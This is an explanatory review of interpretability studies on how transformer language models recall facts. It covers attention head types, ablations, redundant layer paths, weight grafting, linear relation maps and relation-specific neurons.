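Across the whole dataset, subject heads supply 18% of the correct answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. The score is relative to the average over the vocabulary, and the percentages exclude several components that lower it. Among the ten most important heads for each prompt, 37% are subject heads, 33% relation heads and 30% mixed heads.

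A component can add a lot to the correct answer's score without helping the model choose it over similar answers. In the invented example, the relation head supplies half of Italy's score but none of its lead over Spain. In Pythia-2.8B, relation heads and MLPs together supply 54% of the correct answer's score, but they add at least about as much to other answers of the same kind. They help the model prefer "Italy" to "Rome" or "ancient", but its preference for "Italy" over "Spain" must come almost entirely from subject heads and mixed heads.

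The researchers also removed each type of component in turn and measured the loss, which is the negative log probability of the right answer. To limit self-repair, they cut only the direct path to the output. The table shows the percentage increase in loss for the eight relations they report.

| Relation | Loss before removal | Subject heads removed | Relation heads removed | Mixed heads removed | MLPs removed |
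|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | 0.68 | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |
| is in the country of | 0.51 | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
| is from the country of | 1.16 | 197% | 235% | 101% | 256% |
| has the capital city of | 1.41 | 67% | 206% | 91% | 223% |
| plays in the league called the | 1.58 | 170% | 97% | 186% | 105% |
| is a professor at the university of | 0.62 | 128% | 503% | 79% | 714% |
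| is a product by the company of | 0.75 | 112% | 578% | 146% | 249% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | 1.60 | 191% | 11% | 69% | 189% |

Sports and macronutrients differ most. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the right sport is about 0.51. Removing the subject heads lowers this to 0.45, and removing the relation heads lowers it to 0.09. The pattern reverses for macronutrients, where the typical probability of the right answer falls from 0.20 to 0.01 without the subject heads but only to 0.17 without the relation heads.

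The percentages are hard to compare between relations because the starting losses differ by a factor of three. Removing subject heads raises the loss by a larger percentage for "is in the country of" (250%) than for macronutrients (191%), but by a smaller absolute amount (1.3 versus 3.0). The contrast between sports and macronutrients is as clear in absolute terms as in percentages.

The boundaries between head types are a more serious problem for the sports figure. Seven of the ten most important heads for sports are mixed and only two are subject heads, so most of the reading from the athlete's name probably happens in heads that the table doesn't count as subject heads. The 17% rise therefore doesn't show that the model hardly needs the name. Chughtai and colleagues themselves call the boundaries somewhat arbitrary, and the type of head 8 in layer 26 depends on the prompt. It gets 1.815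 for "France" from the Eiffel Tower tokens and 0.086 from the relation tokens, a ratio of 21. For "Italy" and the Colosseum, the ratio is 8.8. The head would be a subject head on the first prompt and a mixed head on the second, and the average over prompts made it mixed.

Each row is also based on very few prompts, and the percentages have no error bars. The rows for "is in the country of" and "is from the country of" have the same possible answers, but one has landmarks as subjects and the other has people. Removing subject heads adds 1.3 to the loss for landmarks and 2.3 for people, while removing relation heads adds 3.6 for landmarks and 2.7 for people. If this difference held in a larger sample, the mix would depend on more than the kind of answer. But with seven landmarks and twelve people, a few unusual names could produce it.

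### Which facts the dataset leaves out

The researchers had good reasons for writing their own prompts, but their choices limit how widely the result applies. They avoided prompts with more than one correct answer, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and answers with synonyms, such as "football" and "soccer". They tried to avoid answers that the model could copy from the prompt, such as the city of the Sydney Opera House, though this landmark still appears as an example subject for "is in the city of". They also avoided attributes that a name gives away, such as the gender of someone called Michael, because the model may not need subject enrichment for those.

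This left mostly well-known facts whose answers come from a small, familiar category such as sports, countries or companies. Such categories favour the additive account, because a component that responds only to "plays the sport of" can raise the scores of a few dozen sports and so rule out nearly the whole vocabulary. "Was born on the date" and "is married to" have far more possible answers, so a relation head would contribute much less to any one of them. The paper gives no measurements for relations like these.

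### Are the contributions independent?

The four types would be cleanly separate if heads that read the relation tokens received information only about the relation. In Pythia-2.8B, this seems roughly true of relation heads, judging by the patching test, but not of mixed heads. For 18 combinations of mixed head and prompt, the researchers stopped every relation token except the last from attending to the subject. They then checked where the right answer ranked in what each head read from the relation tokens. Its rank got worse in 11 cases, improved in 3 and stayed the same in 4. The average fall was 167 places, but it was only 9 without one case in which the answer fell 2,860 places.

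In Pythia-6.9B the separation also fails for relation heads. The head that favoured the right sport for Jordan and Beckham attends only to the relation, so the ten-to-one rule classifies it as a relation head, but it also contributes information about the subject. The rule classifies heads by the position they read, which reliably indicates the information they use only if little has moved between positions. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that their set of mechanisms may not be universal, and that larger models probably use more sophisticated circuits.

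Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, also find attributes at the relation's tokens. They traced how the scores of candidate answers spread across layers and positions, and they divide the recall of a single fact into four stages: enrichment and then attribute extraction at the subject's positions, followed by the same two steps at the relation's positions. In this account, the relation's contribution to the answer builds partly on the subject's.

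Results from newer models also complicate the claim that subject heads retrieve the same attributes regardless of what the question asks. Chughtai and colleagues did find a few heads in Pythia-2.8B that attend to the subject more when the prompt asks for a suitable attribute, such as a country head that attends more when the prompt asks for a country or city. All of these cases concerned countries, and the researchers judged them relatively unimportant. But Niwa and colleagues found that changing the relation altered which heads read the subject at every layer of all four models they tested, and by much more than changing the year did.

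The two studies used different models and different prompts, with Niwa and colleagues putting five completed examples before each question. It is therefore unclear whether misfiring is specific to older models, to prompts without examples, or to certain heads that exist alongside more selective ones. If the relation controls which heads read the subject, the contributions still add up at the output, but the relation has already influenced what the subject contributes.

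### Additivity in newer models

Niwa and colleagues ran the most direct recent test of whether separate contributions sum, though for a different pair of sources. In prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", the year can affect the answer by changing the vector at the subject's name, or the final position can attend to the year directly. They opened each route alone, both together, and neither. In each setting, they measured how far the right answer's score exceeded that of an answer from another year. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B, the gains from the two routes alone summed to within 5% of the gain with both open. In a DeepSeek model based on Llama, the sum was 7% below the gain with both open.

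This result is more informative than a sum of direct effects because the architecture does not guarantee it. Blocking attention changes the input to all later layers, and the two routes could have interfered with or duplicated each other. However, the test covers only the year, and the two routes together account for 69% to 90% of the year's full effect.

The balance also depends on the relation. In all four models, the route through the subject's name supplied 64% to 75% of the combined gain for questions about what office a person held, but only 20% to 46% for questions about an athlete's team. This agreement between models is much better evidence of variation by relation than the small samples in the ablation table, although the two studies measure different things.

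The role of the MLPs seems less settled. In Pythia-2.8B, their direct effect was to raise a whole category of answers. But the year's direct route needed the MLPs at the final position to favour the right club. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) similarly concludes that, for questions with several correct answers, such as the cities of a country, attention carries information about the subject and MLPs promote the answers. Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge that for some relations the MLPs in their model have an indirect effect that depends on the subject, but they do not explain those cases.

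Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, adapted attribution by source token to newer Llama and Qwen models. They trained simple classifiers to identify which of five relations a sentence expressed, using the outputs of attention heads just before the model produced the second name. The classifiers reached 90% to 91% accuracy with the heads' full outputs, but only about 65% with the part each head read from the last token of the subject. This suggests that what heads read from the subject is only loosely tied to the relation, as expected if many heads extract the same attributes whatever the question. The classifiers don't show what the model uses to produce the answer, so the study supports this picture but doesn't test whether the answer is added up from several components.

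How well a model has learned a fact may also affect the mix. In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) continued training GPT-2 Small and Medium on invented people, each with a birth date, city, university, major and employer. At successive points in training, they identified the circuit for these facts and sorted its heads into similar types: mover, relation and mixture heads. The share of mover heads, which roughly correspond to subject heads, rose from almost zero while the circuit was forming. Over the same period, the share of relation heads fell, mostly in the middle and deeper layers, and that of mixture heads stayed about the same. These are shares of the circuit's components, which may differ from shares of the answer's score. Still, some of the differences between relations in Pythia-2.8B may reflect how thoroughly the model had learned each set of facts.

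## Can a model reach the same fact by more than one route?

If several components each raise the answer's score, a model may not need all of them. But the claim that a model has two routes to a fact can mean different things. The routes are redundant if either one is enough to produce the answer, and additive if each supplies part of the answer's score. A model could also use one route for some facts and another for the rest, so that each fact has only one route.

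Researchers can try to tell these cases apart by testing the model with each route open alone, with both open, and with neither open. The invented numbers below show how much the right answer outscores the best wrong answer.

| Arrangement | Both routes open | Only A open | Only B open | Neither open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant routes | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Additive routes | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fact 1, which uses only A | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
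| Fact 2, which uses only B | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Average of facts 1 and 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Averaging the two facts gives exactly the same result as a pair of additive routes, even though each fact has only one route. An average over many facts is therefore weak evidence of additivity. A researcher who records only whether the model answers correctly will also wrongly conclude that additive routes are redundant, because either route alone still puts the right answer ahead by 2.

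*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting the connections in a circuit by how they combine. Connections form an OR gate if any one of them is enough, an AND gate if all are necessary, and an ADDER gate if their contributions sum. A connection belongs to an AND gate if it appears only under noising (corrupting parts of a clean run), to an OR gate if it appears only under denoising (restoring parts of a corrupted run), and to an ADDER gate if it appears under both. The noising and denoising searches must be equally strict, or one will include ADDER connections that the other misses. Most circuit searches use noising alone, so they can miss some or all of a redundant pair.

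An early paper, *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023), describes distinct sets of MLP neurons that seem to store the same fact. This fits the OR pattern because the model can still express the fact if one of two such sets is active, but suppressing both sharply lowers the fact's probability.

### Searching for a minimal path

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, by Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, looks for redundancy in the layers that process the subject's name. It defines a minimal path as a set of layers such that the model answers correctly when the name passes through only those layers, but not if any of them is removed. In the paper's example, the model completes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German".

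They begin by finding where the path can end. An operation called lock takes the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after layer $\ell$ and copies them into the same positions at every higher layer:

$$x_{\text{name}}^{\ell+k} \leftarrow x_{\text{name}}^{\ell} \quad \text{for all } k > 0$$

The upper layers then can't process the name any further, although later tokens can still attend to its frozen vectors. If the researchers freeze the name at too early a layer, the model produces a generic word such as "The". In the example, layer 9 is the earliest layer at which they can freeze the name and the model still answers "German".

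A second operation, isolate, tests whether a chosen set of layers is enough for the model to recall a fact. It uses a counterfactual prompt, whose subject has the same type and token count but a different answer, such as "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". To test layers 4 and 8, the researchers feed the embedding of "Angela Merkel" straight into layer 4, and the output of layer 4 straight into layer 8. At every other layer below 8, they fill the name's positions with vectors from the Bill Gates run, so any token that attends to the name there receives information about Gates. If the model still answers "German", the information about Merkel must have come through layers 4 and 8.

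A greedy search builds the path one jump at a time, always choosing the longest jump that preserves the answer. From the embedding, the search jumps to layer 4, which preserves "German", because a jump to layer 5 changes the answer to "English". From layer 4, the longest successful jump is to layer 8. The search ends when locking the name at the latest layer in the path gives the right answer, or when the path reaches layer 9.

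The researchers ran this search on 2,000 CounterFact prompts per model, all with single-token answers that the model gets right. They then looked for an alternative path by letting the search continue past the layer the lock operation had identified. The path lengths in the table count the embedding as a layer.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of primary path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
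| Average final layer of primary path | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Primary paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average final layer of alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |

The word "non-contiguous" in the paper's title describes Qwen better than Llama, where two-thirds of the primary paths skip no layers. The stronger result is that both models recall facts in several steps. The great majority of paths need at least two layers besides the embedding, so no single layer supplies the fact.

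Information can leave the name at several points, even along a single path. Hochman and colleagues tested this by giving the later layers only the path's final vector and replacing the name's earlier vectors with counterfactual ones. Llama then failed on 44.5% of primary paths and Qwen on 56.05%. In those cases, later tokens apparently need information that they read from the name before its final vector is ready.

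The differences between relations were weak. A broad relation such as continent sometimes took fewer layers than a more specific one such as headquarters, but the ranking of relations differed between the two models and between primary and alternative paths.

The researchers also checked whether the model forms an explicit representation of the full name before it recalls the attribute. They used Patchscopes, which inserts a vector into another prompt and lets the model generate text from it. For names of more than one token, vectors along the primary path yielded the full name in only 12.9% of cases in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. This suggests that the model doesn't need to form a readable version of the name first. It may still have to identify the subject, since the other vectors could do so in a form that Patchscopes can't decode.

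### Does the model use its alternative paths?

The alternative paths show that a model can produce the right answer with other layers when researchers force it to, but it's unclear whether it ever does so by itself. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not use these deeper layers to enrich the name in an ordinary run, and that the paths could be leftovers from training. In an ordinary Llama run, the vectors at the name are sufficient for the answer after about layer 5 on average, so later processing of the name is usually unnecessary.

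The search also affects what the alternative paths look like. It favors long jumps, so it tends to skip early layers when later ones are enough. The paths also depend on the counterfactual vectors, which come from another subject and fill the skipped layers. When a control experiment filled those layers with the path's own most recent vector instead, the average final layer of the alternative paths rose from 13.93 to 17.73 in Llama and from 18.06 to 20.87 in Qwen, but their average length changed by half a layer or less. The number of layers that recall needs therefore seems more stable than their location.

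In this study, a path counts as different if its layers aren't identical to those of the primary path, so the two can overlap. For 35.4% of prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen, at least one path combining the early part of the primary path with the late part of the alternative still gave the right answer. This suggests that some layers can substitute for others, but it doesn't show that the model stores two separate copies of the fact. The search also checks only the model's top answer, so a path that leaves "German" barely ahead of "English" counts as equivalent to one that leaves it far ahead. Some of the apparent redundancy could therefore come from additive contributions. But a greedy search tries only a small share of the possible combinations, so the models probably have more workable paths than it found.

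Self-repair at the final position raises the same problem. When McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer and a later one took over part of its work, they asked which of the two was responsible for the original answer. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They therefore ruled out earlier researchers' suggestion that models learn to keep such backups because of dropout. They conjecture, but did not test, that training occasionally breaks a component by accident, which would favour networks that can cope with the loss.

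### Looking up the answer at the end of the prompt

Two routes can also differ in their steps. In the standard account, the model looks up attributes at the subject's name, but a model could instead copy the name to the final position and look up the attribute there.

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, found this second sequence in how GPT-2 small recalls capital cities. They call it argument passing, because the country acts like the argument $X$ of a function get_capital($X$). They built 225 prompts from 15 countries and 15 templates, such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". Two attention heads, one in layer 9 and one in layer 10, attend mainly to "France" and copy the country's name to the final position. Under the logit lens, the country scores higher than the capital at that position after layer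 9, and the capital overtakes it only after the MLP in layer 10.

To find out what that MLP contributes, Lv and colleagues approximated its output as

$$m^{\ell} \approx b^{\ell} + \sum_h w_h\, a_h^{\ell} + w_r\, r^{\ell}$$

where $a_h^{\ell}$ is the output of head $h$ in the same layer and $r^{\ell}$ is the vector that enters the layer. The weights $w_h$ and $w_r$ show how far the MLP amplifies or cancels information that is already present, and $b^{\ell}$ represents what it adds. They projected $b^{10}$ onto the plane that contains the output vectors for the country and the capital. The projection points almost exactly from the country towards the capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.946, where 1 means the same direction. For the MLP's complete output the figure is only 0.361, and the logit lens applied to that output reveals neither word.

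The regression fits one $b^{10}$ to all the countries, however, so this vector can shift the prediction from countries towards capitals but can't choose between Paris and Tokyo. That choice must depend on country-specific information already at the final position.

This information may include the capital. The layer-9 head's weights convert some countries directly into their capitals, even from the country's raw embedding. So for a single prompt, GPT-2 small can get support for "Paris" both from a head that outputs the capital and from an MLP that acts on the country's name. The study did not test each route alone, so it doesn't establish whether either would be enough.

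### Separating the two places of lookup

Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, tested the two places of lookup separately, using facts that a model learns in fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on 1,000 invented films, each with a pair of real actors. They then gave the models prompts such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with" and swapped weights between the original and fine-tuned versions at individual token positions. For component $c$ at position $t$, the combined model uses

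$$\tilde{\theta}_c(t) = \begin{cases} \theta_c^{\text{original}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 0 \\ \theta_c^{\text{fine-tuned}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 1 \end{cases}$$

where the experimenter sets each $\gamma_c(t)$ to 0 or 1. Activation patching overwrites whatever earlier layers have put into a vector. Grafting leaves that information in place and changes only the computation that comes next, which makes it easier to tell a component that retrieves a fact from one that passes it on.

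What the researchers call the enrichment pathway uses fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name, so the model can succeed only if those weights add the new fact there and the original weights can extract it. What they call the recall pathway uses fine-tuned weights only at the last token, so the model has to recall the fact from a name that the original weights processed. They counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top five tokens.

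With fine-tuned weights at only those two places, the model did nearly as well as the fully fine-tuned one. With fine-tuned weights everywhere else instead, it gave almost no correct answers. Each pathway alone did worse than both together, although one was enough for good accuracy with some models and sentence forms. Results were similar for invented actors and for real films whose casts the researchers had shuffled.

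The recall pathway was much stronger in Llama and Gemma than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. In the two newer models, most of the new information at the last token came from MLPs in the last quarter of the network, together with the matrix that converts the attention heads' results into the layer's output. The rest of the attention mechanism needed to have learned only the form of the task. This resembles argument passing because late MLPs help supply the answer after attention has read the name. GPT-2 XL, by contrast, did fairly well even when only the last token kept its original weights, perhaps because the model extracted the new fact at words between the name and the last token and passed it on.

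These results are good evidence that a model can learn to look up a fact in either place. They are weaker evidence that the two pathways are redundant for the same fact, because the accuracies are averages, and a model could have learned some film pairings at the actor's name and others at the last token. Each pathway alone was also weaker when Nief and colleagues counted only the top answer, when they fine-tuned less aggressively, and when Gemma learned from Wikipedia articles about real films. In the Wikipedia case, the two pathways together still nearly recovered Gemma's full performance. How far these results apply to facts from a model's original training is uncertain.

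### Additive routes for facts that change

The time-dependent facts studied by Niwa and colleagues, such as which club Cristiano Ronaldo played for in 2010, can be tested individually. Information about the year can travel through the subject's name or directly to the final position, and on average the gains from these two routes are roughly additive. The gains were also additive in the invented example of two facts with one route each, so the average doesn't show whether any single fact uses both routes.

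The results for individual prompts rule out that explanation for most facts. Depending on the model, the typical joint gain was 0.34 to 0.81, and the sum of the separate gains typically differed from the joint gain by only 0.05 to 0.07. Both routes helped in 73% to 82% of the prompts where at least one did. With stricter thresholds for what counts as help, that share fell to between 42% and 66%, so a substantial minority of prompts may depend mainly on one route.

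In the route through the name, the vector at the last subject token already favours the right club for the player in the given year, rather than carrying only the date. The researchers copied this vector from a prompt about one year into an otherwise identical prompt about another. This raised the score of the first year's answer and lowered that of the second year's, but hardly affected the answers for other years. To test whether the year simply added the same component to every subject's vector, they estimated such a component from other subjects. It reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect.

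Neither route seems to be a backup for the other. When Niwa and colleagues removed the year's influence from the vectors at the name, the direct route did not contribute more. Its contribution changed by between −0.045 and 0.010 across the four models, and each confidence interval included zero. This lack of compensation differs from self-repair. The result concerns only how the year reaches the answer, and the two routes may share heads and MLPs.

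The prompts always named the year first. If the year came after Ronaldo's name, the vectors at the name could not contain it, and the model could not use the route through the subject. Even with the order fixed, the balance between the routes varied from fact to fact. This variation was largely similar across models, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.82 for every pair. The relation accounts for part of this similarity. The route through the name supplied about half of the combined gain for questions about a person's employer, but only 14% to 34% for questions about who owned something. Both estimates rest on fewer prompts than those for political offices and sports teams.

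## Do different relations use different machinery?

The balance between the two routes for time-dependent facts and the mix of heads in the Pythia-2.8B ablations both varied with the relation, but path lengths in Llama and Qwen differed little. None of these measurements describes the function that turns a subject into an answer. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tried to describe that function with a single linear map for each relation.

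### One linear map per relation

Take the relation "plays the instrument". Let $s$ be the vector at the last token of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and $o$ the vector at the final position after the last layer, from which the model predicts "trumpet". The layers in between compute some complicated function $o = F(s)$. Hernandez and colleagues asked whether one matrix $W$ and one offset $b$ could stand in for $F$ for every musician:

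$$F(s) \approx Ws + b$$

They don't train the matrix. They derive it from the model's Jacobian $J$, which records how much each number in $o$ changes when each number in $s$ changes slightly. Near a known subject $s_i$, the function is roughly $F(s_i) + J_i(s - s_i)$. Averaging over eight example subjects gives

$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_i J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_i \left(F(s_i) - J_i s_i\right)$$

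The resulting slope is too shallow because the model rescales its vectors during the computation, so the researchers multiply $W$ by a constant (2.25 in GPT-J).

Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the linear map and the full model give the same top token. Hernandez and colleagues measured it for 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, using only facts that the model gets right. Faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of the relations. The map did much worse when they applied it to the name's raw embedding, so the map depends on subject enrichment.

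Company CEOs are at the other extreme. GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers more than 6% of the time at any layer. The relations on which these methods did worst had people or companies as answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there are too many such names for the model to encode them linearly at one layer, so it uses a more complicated process that may span several layers.

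A good linear fit describes the function a model computes but doesn't identify the heads or layers that compute it. A poor fit doesn't establish a special mechanism either, because the Jacobian may vary between subjects, in which case an average over eight subjects fits none of them well.

### Does the failure lie in the model or the method?

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the earlier negative result to the method. For each of 42 relations in five models, from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-14B, they trained a linear map on 80% of the subjects and tested it on the rest. They trained each map to match the direction, but not the length, of the unembedding vector of the answer's first token.

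The maps detected a signal in all five entity categories. At the best layer, the mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the correct token's rank) was 0.69 for people, 0.58 for companies, 0.56 for buildings, 0.55 for programming languages and 0.44 for films. The correct token ranked first in 33% to 66% of cases, depending on the model and category.

This weakens the general claim that many relations have no linear encoding, but it doesn't overturn the result for CEOs, because the relations tested for companies include the main founder but not the CEO. The relations tested for people also leave out mothers and fathers. Some of the signal comes from the name itself. For people, the score was already 0.44 before the first layer, presumably because a name often indicates a person's gender, language or country.

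In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on properties of whole sentences, such as tense and truth, in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. A trained probe reproduced the models' answers about tense well, while the Jacobian method failed. Both methods worked for truth. The Jacobian method needed a different prompt, which may explain part of the gap, but the comparison supports the view that this method misses some linear structure.

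Differences between relations persist even with better methods. When Ravfogel and colleagues repeated their analysis on T-REx, a dataset that pairs Wikipedia text with facts from the Wikidata database, the best layer gave the right first token for about 85% of people's languages but only 30% to 40% of their birthplaces.

Scoring only the first token causes a separate problem. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, remeasured faithfulness for 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B. Two relations, presidents' birth years and election years, at first scored 100% because the tokenizer put a separate space token before the digits, and both the map and the model were predicting that space. After correction, the scores were 74% and 79%. When the prompt asked where someone studied, the model answered "University" for 54 of 91 people. A map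 that always returned "University" would score 59%, which is the faithfulness they report for that relation.

### Weights as a memory, or embeddings as a memory

Two theories of storage lead to different expectations about how relations differ. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, treat the weights as an associative memory. Each input $x$ has a random vector $e_x$ of length one, each answer $y$ has a vector $u_y$, and a matrix stores the link from every input to its answer $f(x)$:

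$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)} e_x^{\top}$$

Multiplying this matrix by the vector for one input $z$ gives

$$W e_z = u_{f(z)} + \sum_{x \neq z} (e_x \cdot e_z)\, u_{f(x)}$$

The first term is the right answer. The rest is interference, which stays small because random vectors with many dimensions are almost perpendicular. Nichani and colleagues prove that a matrix with $d^2$ entries can store roughly $d^2$ links, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that a one-layer transformer can store a number of facts roughly proportional to the number of either its attention or its MLP parameters. This agrees with the evidence that attention heads hold some of a model's facts. Under this theory, the weights must store every combination of subject and relation.

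Ravfogel and colleagues propose a geometric theory, in which the model learns the subjects' vectors instead of receiving random ones. In their construction, the vector for a subject is a stack of blocks, one for each relation, and each block holds the code for that relation's answer as a string of 1s and −1s. Attention adds the number $j$ of the requested relation. The MLP then computes

$$\sum_{\ell} \Big( \big[v_\ell - 2|\ell - j|\big]_+ - \big[-v_\ell - 2|\ell - j|\big]_+ \Big)$$

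where $v_\ell$ is the block for relation $\ell$ and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. For the requested relation, $|\ell - j|$ is zero and the block passes through unchanged: an entry of 1 gives $1 - 0$, and an entry of −1 gives $0 - 1$. For any other relation, the formula subtracts at least 2 from every entry, so both brackets are zero and the block vanishes. The same small MLP therefore handles every subject and every relation.

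With $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, the construction needs vectors of only $6R\log_2 N + 1$ dimensions. But the total number of parameters is similar, because the model now stores the facts in its table of embeddings.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether training finds this solution by teaching one-layer transformers random facts about 4,096 subjects. Models that could learn their embeddings memorised up to 16 relations with 128 dimensions, while those with fixed random embeddings needed 512 dimensions for 16. The researchers then froze a trained model, invented new facts, and calculated subject vectors that encoded them. The frozen MLP answered many questions about the new facts without further training, so it must have learned to select attributes and not just memorised the original facts.

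The errors fit this account too. Three models were too small to hold all the facts and had accuracies of 6%, 13% and 59%. Between 78% and 84% of their errors were answers to a different question about the same subject, compared with 0.4% expected by chance.

All of this causal evidence comes from one-layer toy models with random facts. For pretrained models, the study shows only that linear maps can decode attributes. The theories may also describe different stages of the same process. Rohweder and colleagues suggest that lookups in the early and middle layers could enrich the subject's vector, and that the geometric theory then describes how the model selects from it. If so, a relation would be easy to decode when enrichment has made its attribute prominent.

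### What makes a relation easy to decode

Training frequency is one predictor. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), Merullo, Smith and colleagues counted how often each subject and its attribute appeared together in the training data of two OLMo models and GPT-J. They compared these counts with causality, a measure from Hernandez and colleagues. To measure causality, researchers use the linear map in reverse to edit one subject's vector, then check how often the model gives another subject's answer. Across relations, causality correlated with co-occurrence at 0.82.

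Average causality was above 0.9 for relations whose subjects and attributes co-occurred in the training data about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, this was true no matter when in training a relation reached that number. Few-shot accuracy usually tracked causality closely, with some exceptions. For example, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation with 84% accuracy, although causality was only 0.44 and the stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average.

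The link with frequency looks weaker in newer data. For OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues found a correlation of 0.46 between co-occurrence and faithfulness. They used a different measure of linearity and a different type of correlation, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one.

The range of possible answers also matters. The table shows some of the relations that Rohweder and colleagues measured.

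| Relation | Faithfulness | Average number of subjects per answer |
|---|---|---|
| person's sport | 95% | 63.6 |
| landmark's continent | 92% | 189.4 |
| country's capital | 88% | 1.0 |
| company's headquarters | 54% | 4.1 |
| country's currency | 40% | 1.3 |
| person's father | 7% | 1.0 |
| person's mother | 7% | 1.0 |
| company's CEO | 5% | 1.0 |

Each capital, like each CEO, is the answer for only one subject, but the dataset has only 24 countries, compared with hundreds of companies and parents. The number of possible answers therefore seems to matter more than whether each answer is unique. A high score can also be misleading when there are few answers. Merullo and colleagues dropped the continent relation because the answer was Antarctica for 74% of its landmarks.

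Popovič and Färber found a similar pattern in a different task, using probes to identify which relation a sentence expresses rather than what the answer is. In Llama-3.1-8B, precision was lower for relations with many possible answers in Wikidata, and for relations whose subject and object were often linked in other ways. Precision was higher when the probe's evidence came from fewer attention heads. This concentration is a property of the trained probe and doesn't show that the model itself uses fewer heads for those relations.

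These probes can also easily recognise a relation whose answers are hard to decode linearly. One example is the constellation relation, which they recognised with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 99%, among their highest scores.

Rohweder and colleagues made the most surprising prediction of faithfulness, because their method never uses the relation. They put each subject's name in place of the braces in the neutral prompt "{} is known for". They then used Jacobians from other entities of the same type to rank the tokens the model was ready to output about the subject. For each relation, they checked how highly this readout, the entity lens, ranked the model's usual answers. The rank correlation with faithfulness was 0.74 across the 28 relations, and it barely changed when they controlled for the number of subjects per answer and the frequency of the answer tokens.

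In six other models the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. The details of the lens may not matter much, since the ordinary logit lens predicted faithfulness better in Qwen3-8B (0.79 against 0.66). Results for that model also depended heavily on the neutral prompt, with correlations from 0.24 to 0.73. Still, these readouts are taken before the model processes the question, so their success in predicting faithfulness suggests that much of the difference between relations comes from what enrichment has already put into the subject's vector.

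For some relations, the lens score predicts faithfulness poorly. Gender, university and continent were 24 to 29 percentage points more faithful than predicted, probably because a map can do well by choosing among a few common tokens. Fathers, mothers and CEOs were 26 to 38 points less faithful than predicted.

### Neurons that respond to one relation

The studies of linear maps treat the network between subject and answer as a single function. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, searched it for MLP neurons that respond to a relation whatever the subject. They tested 12 relations in two sizes of Llama-2. For each relation, they measured how well every neuron's average activation separated prompts about that relation from prompts about the others, and kept the best 3,000, about 0.4% of the MLP neurons in the 7-billion-parameter model.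 Most of these neurons were in the middle layers.

They then set those neurons to zero and asked 50 new questions per relation, about subjects that had not been used to select the neurons. Accuracy fell for most relations, while switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. This is good evidence that the neurons matter for the relation and not only for particular subjects. A stricter control would have used random neurons that were as active as the selected ones.

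It is less clear what the neurons do. All the prompts for a relation had similar wording, so the neurons might recognise the question instead of retrieving the answer. Switching them off also reduced accuracy on translated questions in most of the five other languages tested, so they don't respond only to particular English words. But a neuron that detects the concept of a CEO in any language could still be helping the model interpret the question.

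The number of neurons that mattered varied widely between relations. Switching off 50 neurons cut accuracy on questions about constellations from 80% to 50%, but the model still answered about 20% of questions about occupations correctly with 50,000 switched off. Liu and colleagues suggest that relations with fewer possible answers depend on fewer neurons.

The effects of switching off neurons also accumulated. Across the 12 relations, the smaller model answered 103 questions correctly with 1,000 neurons off but failed on them with 3,000 off. When the researchers switched off only the additional 2,000 neurons, the model failed on 25 of these questions. Most of the failures therefore required both groups to be off, as one would expect if their contributions add up or one group can compensate for the other.

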